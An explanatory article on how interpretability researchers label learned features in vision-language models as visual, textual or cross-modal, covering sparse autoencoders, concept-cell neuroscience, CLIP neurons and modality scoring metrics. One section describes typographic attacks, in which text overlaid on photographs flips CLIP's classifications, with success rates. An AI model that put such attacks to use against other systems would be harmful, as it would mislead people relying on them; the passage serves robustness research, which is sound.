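# How interpretability researchers decide a learned feature's modality and location

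## Features, modalities and three meanings of location

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers look for parts of these lists that vary with something a person can name, such as a dog, a colour or a line of French, and call each such part a feature. Many current models accept more than one kind of input, or modality, most often images and text and sometimes audio. Researchers tend to label features in these models as visual, textual or cross-modal. A cross-modal feature responds to the same concept in pictures and in words.

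Researchers usually choose a feature's modality label after seeing which inputs make the feature fire (take a value well above zero). How well that evidence supports the label depends on how the model takes in images and on what "visual" means.

### Two ways of combining images and text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the standard example of a joint-embedding model. CLIP has two separate networks, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a projection into a common space, so a whole photograph becomes one vector and a whole caption becomes one vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training compares all N × N combinations by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both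 to length 1), raising the similarity of the N true pairs and lowering that of the N² − N false ones. A caption therefore only has to be closer to its own photograph than to others, without being at the same point. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.

A generative vision-language model produces text, and it mixes image and text input much earlier. A language model works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA by adding image tokens to that sequence. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each small square patch. A learned matrix W then converts each vector into one with the same number of coordinates as the language model's word vectors. The same layers then process both image and text tokens.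 Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, while holding the language model fixed, so W had to produce vectors that an unmodified text model could use. They then trained the language model as well.

The order of the sequence matters a lot for what follows. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, describes LLaVA's image tokens as a prefix to the written instruction, and *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) also writes its input with image tokens before text tokens. This order is a convention, since Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question in LLaVA's original training.

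These language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Their attention mechanism carries information between positions, but each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, information can flow from the image patches to every word of the question, but not in the other direction.

Some generative models have no image tokens in their sequence. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) notes that some models bring in the image through cross-attention modules, extra components that give text positions direct access to the image encoder's output. The discussion of sequence order below concerns LLaVA-type models, which do have image tokens in their sequence.

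### Neurons, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activations. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, studied neurons in a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They counted each output of the activation function in a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer block that processes every position separately) as a neuron. Each of the model's 32 blocks has 11,008 of these, so they had 352,256 neurons to label.

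Much other work looks instead at the residual stream, a running vector that a transformer keeps at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back in. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space together with the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything, and researchers look for directions in the space.

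There may also be more features than coordinates. On the superposition hypothesis, a network stores extra features along directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic, has two steps. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a value for each latent i:

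$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions d_i plus a constant vector c:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises latent activity, so most latents stay at zero on most inputs. Other SAEs get sparsity by keeping only the few largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

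In a toy example of the arithmetic, activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three latents. All constants are zero, and the encoder and decoder share the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart, and a plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other.

| Token | Activation x | Latents 1, 2, 3 | Reconstruction |
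|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch showing a dog | (2.0, 0.1) | 2.0, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0.0) |
| The word "dog" | (1.5, −0.2) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0.0) |
| Image patch showing grass | (−0.9, 1.6) | 0, 1.8, 0 | (−0.9, 1.6) |
| A full stop | (−0.6, −1.0) | 0, 0, 1.2 | (−0.6, −1.0) |

For the dog patch, the dot products with the three directions are 2.0, −0.9 and −1.1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder outputs 2.0 × d₁ = (2.0, 0.0), which differs from the original by 0.1 in one coordinate. The scheme works only while few latents are active together. For x = d₁ + d₂, the encoder gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the decoder outputs half of x.

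Real SAEs differ mostly in scale. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had between about 1 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary can fail to capture up to 35% of it.

A researcher reading the table would call latent 1 a cross-modal "dog" feature, latent 2 visual and latent 3 textual based entirely on which tokens activated each one, because nothing in the equations refers to dogs, images or text. With millions of tokens, people tend to judge by the strongest activations. The best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is named "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments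 on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that such names are falsely reassuring, since the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this feature is active. A modality label based only on the strongest activations could mislead in the same way.

### What "visual feature" can mean

At least four different properties go by this name.

In the loosest sense, a visual feature is one that fires on image input. Xu and colleagues call a neuron visual when it responds strongly to image tokens and weakly to text tokens, and they assign the labels "text" and "multi-modal" on the same principle. The label describes a pattern of activity, so it would fit a neuron that responded to every image patch regardless of what the patch showed.

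A feature can also be visual because it represents something seen, even when the model has received no image. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of results the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, describes a feature in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that fires on the eyes of a face, whether the face is made of keyboard characters or written in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. All of this input was text, so a rule based on input would classify the feature as a text feature.

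The eye feature is also active on ordinary prose about eyes in several languages, so it may represent the concept of an eye in any form, in which case "visual" is the wrong word for it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may also represent a concept in any form, since it fires on photographs of the bridge even though Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

Finally, people may mean that the model uses the feature when it handles images. Recorded activity cannot establish this. In *Line of Sight*, a study of LLaVA-Next, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) point out that linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations, often find directions that have no causal effect on what the model does. They argue that researchers must show that a direction affects the model's output before concluding that the model uses it.

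These properties do not always occur together. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models and found that most latents fire almost exclusively on one modality. Yet many of those latents point in directions that barely distinguish image vectors from text vectors, so a latent that fires only on images does not necessarily encode "this is an image".

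### Where a feature is

"Location" is also ambiguous. It can mean a token's sequence position (its place in the order the model receives its input), a patch's spatial position (its row and column in the image), or a feature's network location (the component and layer at which researchers measured it).

Suppose a model cuts each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and takes the patches row by row, so the image fills positions 1 to 16 and the text starts at 17. The patch in row 2, column 3 is at position 7, and the patch directly below it is at position 11. Positions 4 and 5 are neighbours in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the picture. Position in the picture and position in the sequence are therefore distinct, but they are strongly related. A feature that activates more strongly at the top of the image also activates more strongly near the start of the sequence. CLIP's final vectors have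 neither kind of position, because each one summarises a whole input.

Studies examine different network locations. Xu and colleagues examined feed-forward neurons in every block, Templeton and colleagues the residual stream halfway through the model, and Rajaram and colleagues the residual stream at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. A label assigned at layer 16 applies only to that layer, and it doesn't establish where the feature arose. Elhage and colleagues explain that information in the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it, so a direction found at layer 16 may have been present since layer 3. Sometimes the network location determines the modality. CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so every feature inside it responds to image input, and any writing it responds to is writing in a picture.

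In the 4 × 4 layout, the toy example has the dog patch at position 7, the grass patch at 14, the word "dog" at 21 and the full stop at 24. If latent 2 fires on many image tokens and never on text over ten thousand pictures, it could be responding to visual content or to early positions, because every image token is in positions 1 to 16 and every text token comes later. Only a different layout could separate these explanations; another million pictures in the same layout would not help. Grass also tends to be at the bottom of photographs, so latent 2 might follow grass, the lower rows, or the positions those rows occupy.

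Text tokens are ambiguous in a similar way. By a middle layer, attention may have copied information from the patch at position 7 to the word "dog" at position 21. Elhage and colleagues describe attention's basic function as moving information between tokens' residual streams, and they believe that part of a token's stream is often reserved for information about other tokens. Image information does pass into text positions in LLaVA-Next, and Rajaram and colleagues place this in the early-to-middle layers. So latent 1 may fire at position 21 because of the word or because of the picture. "Text token" refers to where the researcher took the measurement, and the information may have come from elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' data, every sample paired an image with text, and their "text" and "multi-modal" labels are open to both readings.

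### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a feature fires on a modality. Recorded activations can support it, subject to the doubts about position.

The claim that a feature represents a concept across modalities requires more evidence than activity on both kinds of input. A latent that fired on photographs of dogs and on full stops would be active on both without representing anything they have in common. The feature has to respond to matching content in both modalities and stay inactive on other content. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for part of this requirement, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations per feature against the proposed description, all from the SAE's training data, which was text. For images they only showed examples, so the evidence that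 the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge is weaker for images than for text.

The strongest claim, that the model uses the feature across modalities, requires intervention to test. A researcher can ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, or steer with it by adding its direction. To ablate latent 1, a researcher would subtract 2.0 × d₁ at the dog patch and check whether the model's caption still mentions a dog, then do the equivalent at the word "dog" in a prompt with no image. An effect in the text-only prompt would show that the model uses the feature in text, but not whether it uses the feature in images. "Use" can also mean different things, such as recognizing something or drawing it. Anthropic notes that a feature that fires reliably in the presence of a smile may or may not carry the information needed to draw one.

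## Testing one feature with the same concept in different forms

The most direct way to check whether a feature represents a concept is to present the concept in several forms, such as photographs, drawings and words, and see which ones make the feature fire. Researchers also include near-misses, which share something with the concept but are not examples of it. Neuroscientists used this procedure on human brain cells well before anyone applied it to networks that combine images and text.

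### The "Halle Berry" cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded the firing of cells in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients. The patients already had electrodes deep in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began.

In a morning screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers then identified the pictures that activated at least one unit (a single cell, or a few cells that the recording could not separate). For a later session, they collected three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in those pictures, varying clothing, size and viewpoint, and mixed in pictures of other things. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in random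 order. In 18 of the 21 sessions, patients also saw written names.

A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes (electrical pulses) between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and more than 5 standard deviations above its baseline average. The two-spike minimum matters because many of these cells are almost silent. For a unit that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, the standard-deviation threshold was only 0.82 spikes, so a median of one spike would have passed it. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested with.

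The researchers calculated the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to test whether a unit responded to a person or just to one photograph. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the person produces more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting as half. Suppose three pictures of the person produce 6, 5 and 2 spikes, and four other pictures produce 3, 0, 0 and 0. The person's picture produces more spikes in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.92. If a unit's response didn't depend on the person's identity, the area would be about 0.5. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of pictures and called a unit invariant only if the area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99 others. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant, with a median area of 0.94.

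One unit, in a patient's right hippocampus, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry, so the costume can't explain the response. It also responded to the letters "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her face. Only eight of the 132 units responded to a person or object and to the matching name, but to no other name.

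How researchers label a cell can depend on which control pictures they show. The Aniston unit fired to all seven pictures showing her by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures in that session. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review, reports that the unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Without pictures of Kudrow, it looks like a cell for one person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cautioned that each cell may respond to other things too, because they could show only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures and still found an effective one quickly.

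Another of their units responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient believed that both buildings were the Sydney Opera House. The unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower", so its response to the temple probably wasn't a failure of selectivity. A network can misidentify pictures too, so if a feature for one landmark fires on a picture of another, it's worth asking the model what the picture shows before counting the response as an error.

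The patients saw all of these stimuli, including the written names. Later experiments added sound. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a unit that fired to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, which is evidence across two modalities, vision and hearing. The unit also fired, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

Testing with pictures alone would not have identified the concept cells in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events*. The paper reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name, and it reserves the term "concept cell" for those 86.

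### Pictures of words in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar behaviour in CLIP's image encoder. Their best-known example, neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of a mid-sized CLIP model, fired on photographs of spiders and Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". For comparison, they showed a neuron from an older image classifier that responded to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

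In the terms used here, neuron 244 responds to several formats within one modality, although Goh and colleagues called it multimodal. Every stimulus was an image, including the word "spider", because CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels. Goh and colleagues explain that "responding to text" means the model reads text in images. The neuron's response across formats is still a real finding, because a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word share almost no visual structure.

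They relied mainly on two tools. For dataset examples, they ran a large collection of images through the network and looked at the ones that activated a neuron most. For feature visualization, they created an image by adjusting its pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. When a neuron has several different triggers, the resulting image is often a jumble or shows just one of them, so the researchers added a term that pushes the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They also turned English words into images and recorded which words each neuron responded to most.

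All of these methods concentrate on the strongest activations. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also sampled images at every level of activation and had a person sort them into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. One neuron responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations were on flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly followed people's ethnicity, a pattern that the top images alone would not have shown. They point out that the method measures only how often a concept is present when the neuron fires, not how often the neuron fails to fire when the concept is present.

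Written words need their own controls because a neuron may be responding to spelling. CLIP has a neuron that detects "-ing", and another that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Before concluding that a neuron connects the word "spider" with the animal, researchers would want to test it on words that look like "spider" but mean something else. The format of the images can also affect the results. Researchers found a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between CLIP's vectors for images of two different words, largely because both images showed black text on a white background. To compare the words' meanings, they first subtracted the average vector for images of 10,000 words.

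Because these neurons respond so strongly to writing, Goh and colleagues tested whether a written label could override what an image shows, in what they called a typographic attack. They overlaid a short text at eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and counted how often the attack changed CLIP's top answer to the intended class.

| Overlaid text | Intended class | Success rate |
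|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The researchers found the piggy-bank attack by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. OpenAI, which built CLIP, describes a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The attacks show that writing in an image can change CLIP's output, but they don't show that any one neuron causes the change, because the overlaid text affects many neurons.

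Later work confirmed that the problem is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which typographic attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Dyslexify* (2025) overlaid wrong labels at random places in images and trained linear probes to recover the labels from CLIP's internal activations. At the final layer, the probes were more than 99% accurate in every model tested. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing parts of CLIP's attention mechanism tied to written text helped the model recognize objects in attacked images. Reading words and recognizing objects therefore seem to depend on partly different components, even though some neurons respond to both words and objects.

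### Features learned from text that fire on photographs

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both text and images, so researchers can test a feature in two modalities. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found more abstract features that their SAEs had learned from text and that also fired on relevant images. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive. Another feature, for security vulnerabilities in code, fired on images of people bypassing security measures.

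The SAE was trained only on text, so it could not have learned to assign a photograph and its description to the same latent. An SAE trained on images and their captions together could do so even if the model represents them quite differently. This SAE's weights were fixed before it received any images, so a latent could fire on a photograph only if Claude's activations for that photograph pointed partly in a direction the SAE had learned from text.

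This does not rule out a feature that responds to images in general. Templeton and colleagues found that some features fired strongly on many images regardless of what was in them. They used a picture of the singer Taylor Swift as a negative example and discarded every feature that was active on it. They then looked at the strongest remaining features for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature came first, followed by two features that fire on text about places in San Francisco and on San Francisco phone numbers, and one that fires on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

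A picture of Taylor Swift is a weak control for a bridge feature. It rules out a feature that fires on any image, but not one that fires on outdoor scenes, water or suspension bridges. A photograph of a similar bridge in another city would be a much harder test.

The same researchers did carefully test a feature for code errors on a series of near-misses, using only text. They first noticed the feature when it fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code.

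- It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python.
- It stayed silent on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not detect typos in general.
- It fired on code that divided by zero, which contains no typo, so it was not limited to typos in code.

Each test targeted a specific rival explanation, and together they support a fairly precise label.

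An SAE trained on text gives a biased sample of Claude's features. If Claude has directions that vary only between images, such as one for motion blur, the SAE is unlikely to learn them. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate what share of Claude's visual features are cross-modal.

### Faces drawn with characters and code

In Anthropic's 2025 study of drawings, Claude received pictures as text, the reverse of the CLIP case. Some were ASCII art, made of keyboard characters, and others were SVG code, which lists shapes with their coordinates, sizes and colours. In this study, a "cross-modal" feature is one that responds to the same concept across these formats and ordinary prose.

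The researchers began with smiley faces that Claude had generated, and removed every comment or description that might identify a part of the face. This control is important because SVG code often contains comments such as "left eye", which would make a feature that responded only to the word "eye" appear to recognize the drawing. With this text removed, the eye feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 still fired on the characters or shapes that formed the eyes.

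Next, they looked for the smallest amount of context that would activate the feature. An @ sign did not activate it alone, but did when it followed one underscore and a forehead made of slashes, which were enough to establish the top of a head. In SVG, the eyes activated the feature only if a circle for the face came before them. These results rule out the simplest alternatives, that the feature responds to the @ character itself or to any small circle in SVG code.

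The researchers then gave the model a complete face, with a yellow fill in the SVG version, but moved the eyes above it. The activation disappeared. Claude is autoregressive, so nothing that comes after the eyes can affect its activations there. The test is therefore equivalent to showing the eyes with no face, which the minimum-context tests had already covered. It doesn't show that the feature requires eyes to be inside a face.

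Lines of SVG code can be reordered without changing the coordinates of the shapes they draw. Using a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic rearranged the four lines that formed a dog's eyes. The circle that moved to the top of the code, ahead of the dog's torso, lost its activation, while the other parts of the eyes kept theirs. Similarly, in a dog drawn by a person, the nose activated no nose feature when its code came before the eyes, but activated one after the researchers moved it below them. These features therefore depend on the order of the text as well as on the picture it describes.

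The features also fired on the wrong parts of the drawing. The eye feature fired on the dog's ears and nose. When the researchers moved the curves that formed the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature fired most on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. Anthropic compares this to people seeing faces in clouds, and leaves open whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes was responsible. The evidence on surface details is mixed. The researchers describe the Haiku feature as sensitive to the colour of circles and the dimensions of the drawing, but later call the features in both models quite resilient to changes in colour and radius. Activation values for a systematic set of variants would help settle how much these details matter.

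The researchers also tested whether features could change what the model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, it produced nearly the same face with a slightly lower smile. They then steered the model with features they had found using plain sentences about smiles, eyes, cats and so on. Steering negatively with a "say smile" feature straightened the mouth at intermediate strength and turned it into a frown at higher strength. The same feature produced a frown in ASCII art. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

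Anthropic calls features like "say smile" motor neurons, because their main effect on next-word predictions is to make words for a particular concept more likely. They worked better for steering the model than perceptual features, which fire on input about the concept. The study's best evidence that features recognise a concept therefore comes partly from different features than its best evidence that they control the model's output.

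The steering results connect the formats, since features chosen from prose changed drawings in ways that fit the features' meanings. But the researchers call the work preliminary. They show selected examples without saying how many features they tried, and they haven't investigated how the model gets from characters and code to a concept such as an eye.

### Stimuli and controls for a "dog" feature

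The studies above suggest how to test a single feature thoroughly. Suppose a researcher claims that a latent in a LLaVA-type model, like latent 1 in the toy example, represents dogs in both images and text. The table lists the results that would support this claim and the alternative explanation each would rule out. The researcher reads the latent's activation at the image tokens for photographs and at the text tokens for typed words.

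| Stimulus | Supporting result | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of different breeds, poses and settings | Fires on nearly all | A response to one breed, pose or picture |
| The same settings without a dog | Silent | A response to lawns, leads or other things that often appear with dogs |
| Photographs of cats, foxes and wolves | Silent or much weaker | A response to fur or to four-legged animals |
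| Photographs of bridges, food and furniture | Silent | A response to any image |
| Line drawings and cartoons of dogs | Fires | A response to photographic texture |
| Sentences about dogs, with no image in the prompt | Fires | Image information copied into text positions |
| "Hound", "puppy" and the Spanish "perro" | Fires | A response to the letters d-o-g |
| "Dig", "dogma" and "hot dog" | Silent | A response to similar spelling |
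| Sentences about cats or about tax law | Silent | A response to animals in general, or to any text |
| A cat photograph with "dog" written on it | Silent at patches showing only the cat | A typographic effect on the whole image |
| Dog photographs after a long text, and the word "dog" at the start of a prompt | Fires | A response limited to the usual position of images or text |

A picture of the printed word "dog" is also worth including, but it is image input, so it can't replace the typed word. An ASCII or SVG drawing of a dog tests another text format. The drawing should contain no comments, and the parts that make the animal recognizable should come first.

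The researcher should score images and text separately. If the latent fires on every dog photograph but on no dog sentence or control, the ROC area is 1.0 for the photographs and 0.5, which is chance, for the sentences. Pooling equal numbers of dog photographs and dog sentences gives 0.75, which looks like fairly good evidence for a cross-modal feature even though the latent does not respond to text at all.

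Some failures would only call for a narrower or broader label. A latent that fires on photographs of dogs but not on cartoons of them might represent photographed dogs, and one that fires equally on dogs and wolves might represent canines. If the latent doesn't fire on a drawing of a dog, the researcher should ask the model what the drawing shows, because a dog latent wouldn't be expected to fire if the model mistook the drawing for a horse.

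Finally, the test needs different stimuli from those the researcher used to find the latent, just as the patients saw new pictures of the same people after the screening session. Suppose someone searches a million latents for one that responds more strongly to each of ten dog photographs than to any of ten other photographs. If every latent's values were random, each would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of passing, so about five would pass by luck. Repeating the test with twenty new photographs would almost certainly eliminate all five. Researchers who want to label a whole dictionary use automatic scores instead, because building such sets takes work for every concept.

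## Scoring many features by how strongly each modality activates them

To score features automatically, a researcher runs a large collection of images and texts through the model, records the activations, and compares how active each feature was on the images with how active it was on the text. The researcher doesn't have to choose a concept first, so one run can label every feature in a dictionary. Scoring methods differ in what they average and in their cutoffs between categories, and changing either can change a feature's label.

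### The modality score

Papadimitriou and colleagues define the modality score of latent i as

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

Here z_i is the latent's activation, and the two averages are taken over all image inputs and all text inputs, including those where the latent is inactive. A latent that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. One that activates only on images scores 1, and one that activates only on text scores 0. Because each modality is averaged separately, doubling the number of captions doesn't change the score as long as the new captions resemble the old ones.

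A score near 0.5 means that the two averages are similar, but it doesn't show that the latent responds to matching content. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a latent "unimodal" or "bimodal" according to which inputs activate it, and "modality-specific" or "cross-modal" according to the information it carries. A threshold on the modality score can show that a latent is bimodal, but showing that it is cross-modal requires other tests.

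Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated the score for SAEs trained on the encoder models CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and on the autoregressive model AIMv2. They passed COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, through the models to obtain 600,000 vectors. Each SAE had 4,096 latents. In CLIP-style models each vector summarises a whole image or caption, so the number of tokens doesn't affect the averages.

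In all four models, the scores were concentrated at 0 and 1, with some latents clustered around 0.5. This may be partly due to how an SAE selects which latents to activate, rather than to the models themselves.

### Energy, random seeds and training mixtures

A plain histogram of scores counts every latent once, however rarely it fires. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore also weighted each latent by its energy, which they define as its average activation over the dataset. The top 512 latents accounted for about 99% of the energy and the other 3,584 for the remaining 1%, so an average latent in the top 512 counts about 700 times as much as an average latent in the rest.

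Weighting can greatly change the histogram. If the 512 strong latents all scored 0 or 1 and the 3,584 weak ones all scored 0.5, an unweighted histogram would put 87.5% of latents in the middle, while a weighted one would put 1% of the energy there. Weighting changed the real histogram less, since the peaks at 0 and 1 were already the highest. After weighting, almost all of the energy was at the two ends.

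Energy also predicts which latents reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 activations, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the starting weights). They compared two dictionaries by pairing each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, then averaging the similarity across pairs. The average was 0.16 for the whole dictionary but 0.92 for the 512 highest-energy latents. If the pairing was roughly the same in both calculations, the remaining latents average only about 0.05, so they barely resemble their counterparts in other runs.

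A modality label for one of these weak latents therefore describes one training run as much as the model. The weak latents can still be meaningful. Some fired on coherent but rare things, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while typical high-energy latents fired on "red" or "two women".

The same researchers also trained SAEs on seven data mixtures, ranging from five image vectors per text vector to five text vectors per image vector. The SAEs learned more latents for whichever modality made up most of their training data, but the high-energy latents stayed much the same. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, which is weaker than the numerical comparison of seeds. Still, a statement such as "60% of the latents are visual" clearly depends on the SAE's training data. Rajaram and colleagues took this into account when they trained their SAEs on LLaVA-Next, and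 argue that researchers need to balance the number of image and text tokens.

High energy is a good reason to trust that a latent will reappear, but a poor measure of how much it matters for meaning. Yaks are rare in COCO, so a yak latent has low energy and would barely show up in the weighted histogram even if it worked perfectly in both modalities. A latent that is active on every image, regardless of content, would have high energy and a score of 1. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few high-energy latents that act as a constant offset for one modality. The weighted histogram therefore measures how much of the activation belongs to single-modality latents, not what share of the model's concepts are specific to one modality.

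### Unequal numbers of tokens

In a LLaVA-type model, researchers average a feature's activation over tokens, and an image usually has far more tokens than the accompanying text. Suppose an image has 576 tokens (a 24 × 24 grid of patches), the text has 64, and a feature has the averages below.

| | Tokens | Mean activation | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 576 | 0.10 | 57.6 |
| Text | 64 | 0.40 | 25.6 |
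| Image share | | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 | 57.6 / 83.2 = 0.69 |

On average, the feature is four times as active on text tokens as on image tokens, so its modality score, which uses means, is 0.20. Summing the activations instead gives 0.69, which would classify the feature as visual. The summed score also depends on the length of the text. With 200 text tokens at the same average activation of 0.40, it falls to 0.42, which would classify the feature as slightly textual.

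Summed activations show where most of a feature's activity occurs. A modality label is normally meant to describe how the feature responds to each kind of token, which requires mean activations.

*MoMoVL* (2026) describes the same problem in models that route each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called "experts". In one such model, MolmoE-1B, only 12 of 61 experts that mainly served image tokens were active on at least 25% of text tokens. Image tokens far outnumber text tokens, so activity counts that pool the two understate the importance of the experts that serve text. The paper recommends counting activity separately for each modality.

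Even with separate averages for each modality, researchers must choose whether to pool all image tokens in the dataset or average within each example first. If one image has 576 tokens with a mean activation of 0.1 and another has 2,880 tokens with a mean of 0.5, pooling gives 0.43 and averaging the two means gives 0.30. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) averages within each example and modality first, so that large images and long texts don't dominate.

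The scale of the activations can matter as much as the number of tokens. If a model's text vectors produce larger activations overall, every latent's score moves towards text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying text energy by 1/5 before calculating the score, so a latent with equal energy in both modalities scores 0.83 instead of 0.50. This correction may well be sensible, but scores with and without it are not comparable.

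Dhimoïla and colleagues define energy as the average squared activation, while Papadimitriou and colleagues use the plain average. Squaring gives more weight to rare, strong responses. For example, a latent that reaches 4.0 on 5% of images and 0.4 on 50% of captions has a plain average of 0.2 in both modalities, so its score is 0.50. Its average squared activation is 0.80 on images and 0.08 on captions, which gives a score of 0.91.

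### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, calculate a ratio for each image-caption pair and then average the ratios. For feature k and m pairs, their Modality Dominance Score is

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{a^{\text{image}}_{jk}}{a^{\text{image}}_{jk} + a^{\text{text}}_{jk}}$$

where the two a values are the feature's activations on the image and the caption of pair j. The activations can't be allowed to have opposite signs, or the ratio could leave the range from 0 to 1, so features that can go negative (such as CLIP's raw coordinates) need absolute values. Yan and colleagues applied the score to 1,024 features in each of several versions of CLIP, using about 15,000 pairs from a collection of captioned web images.

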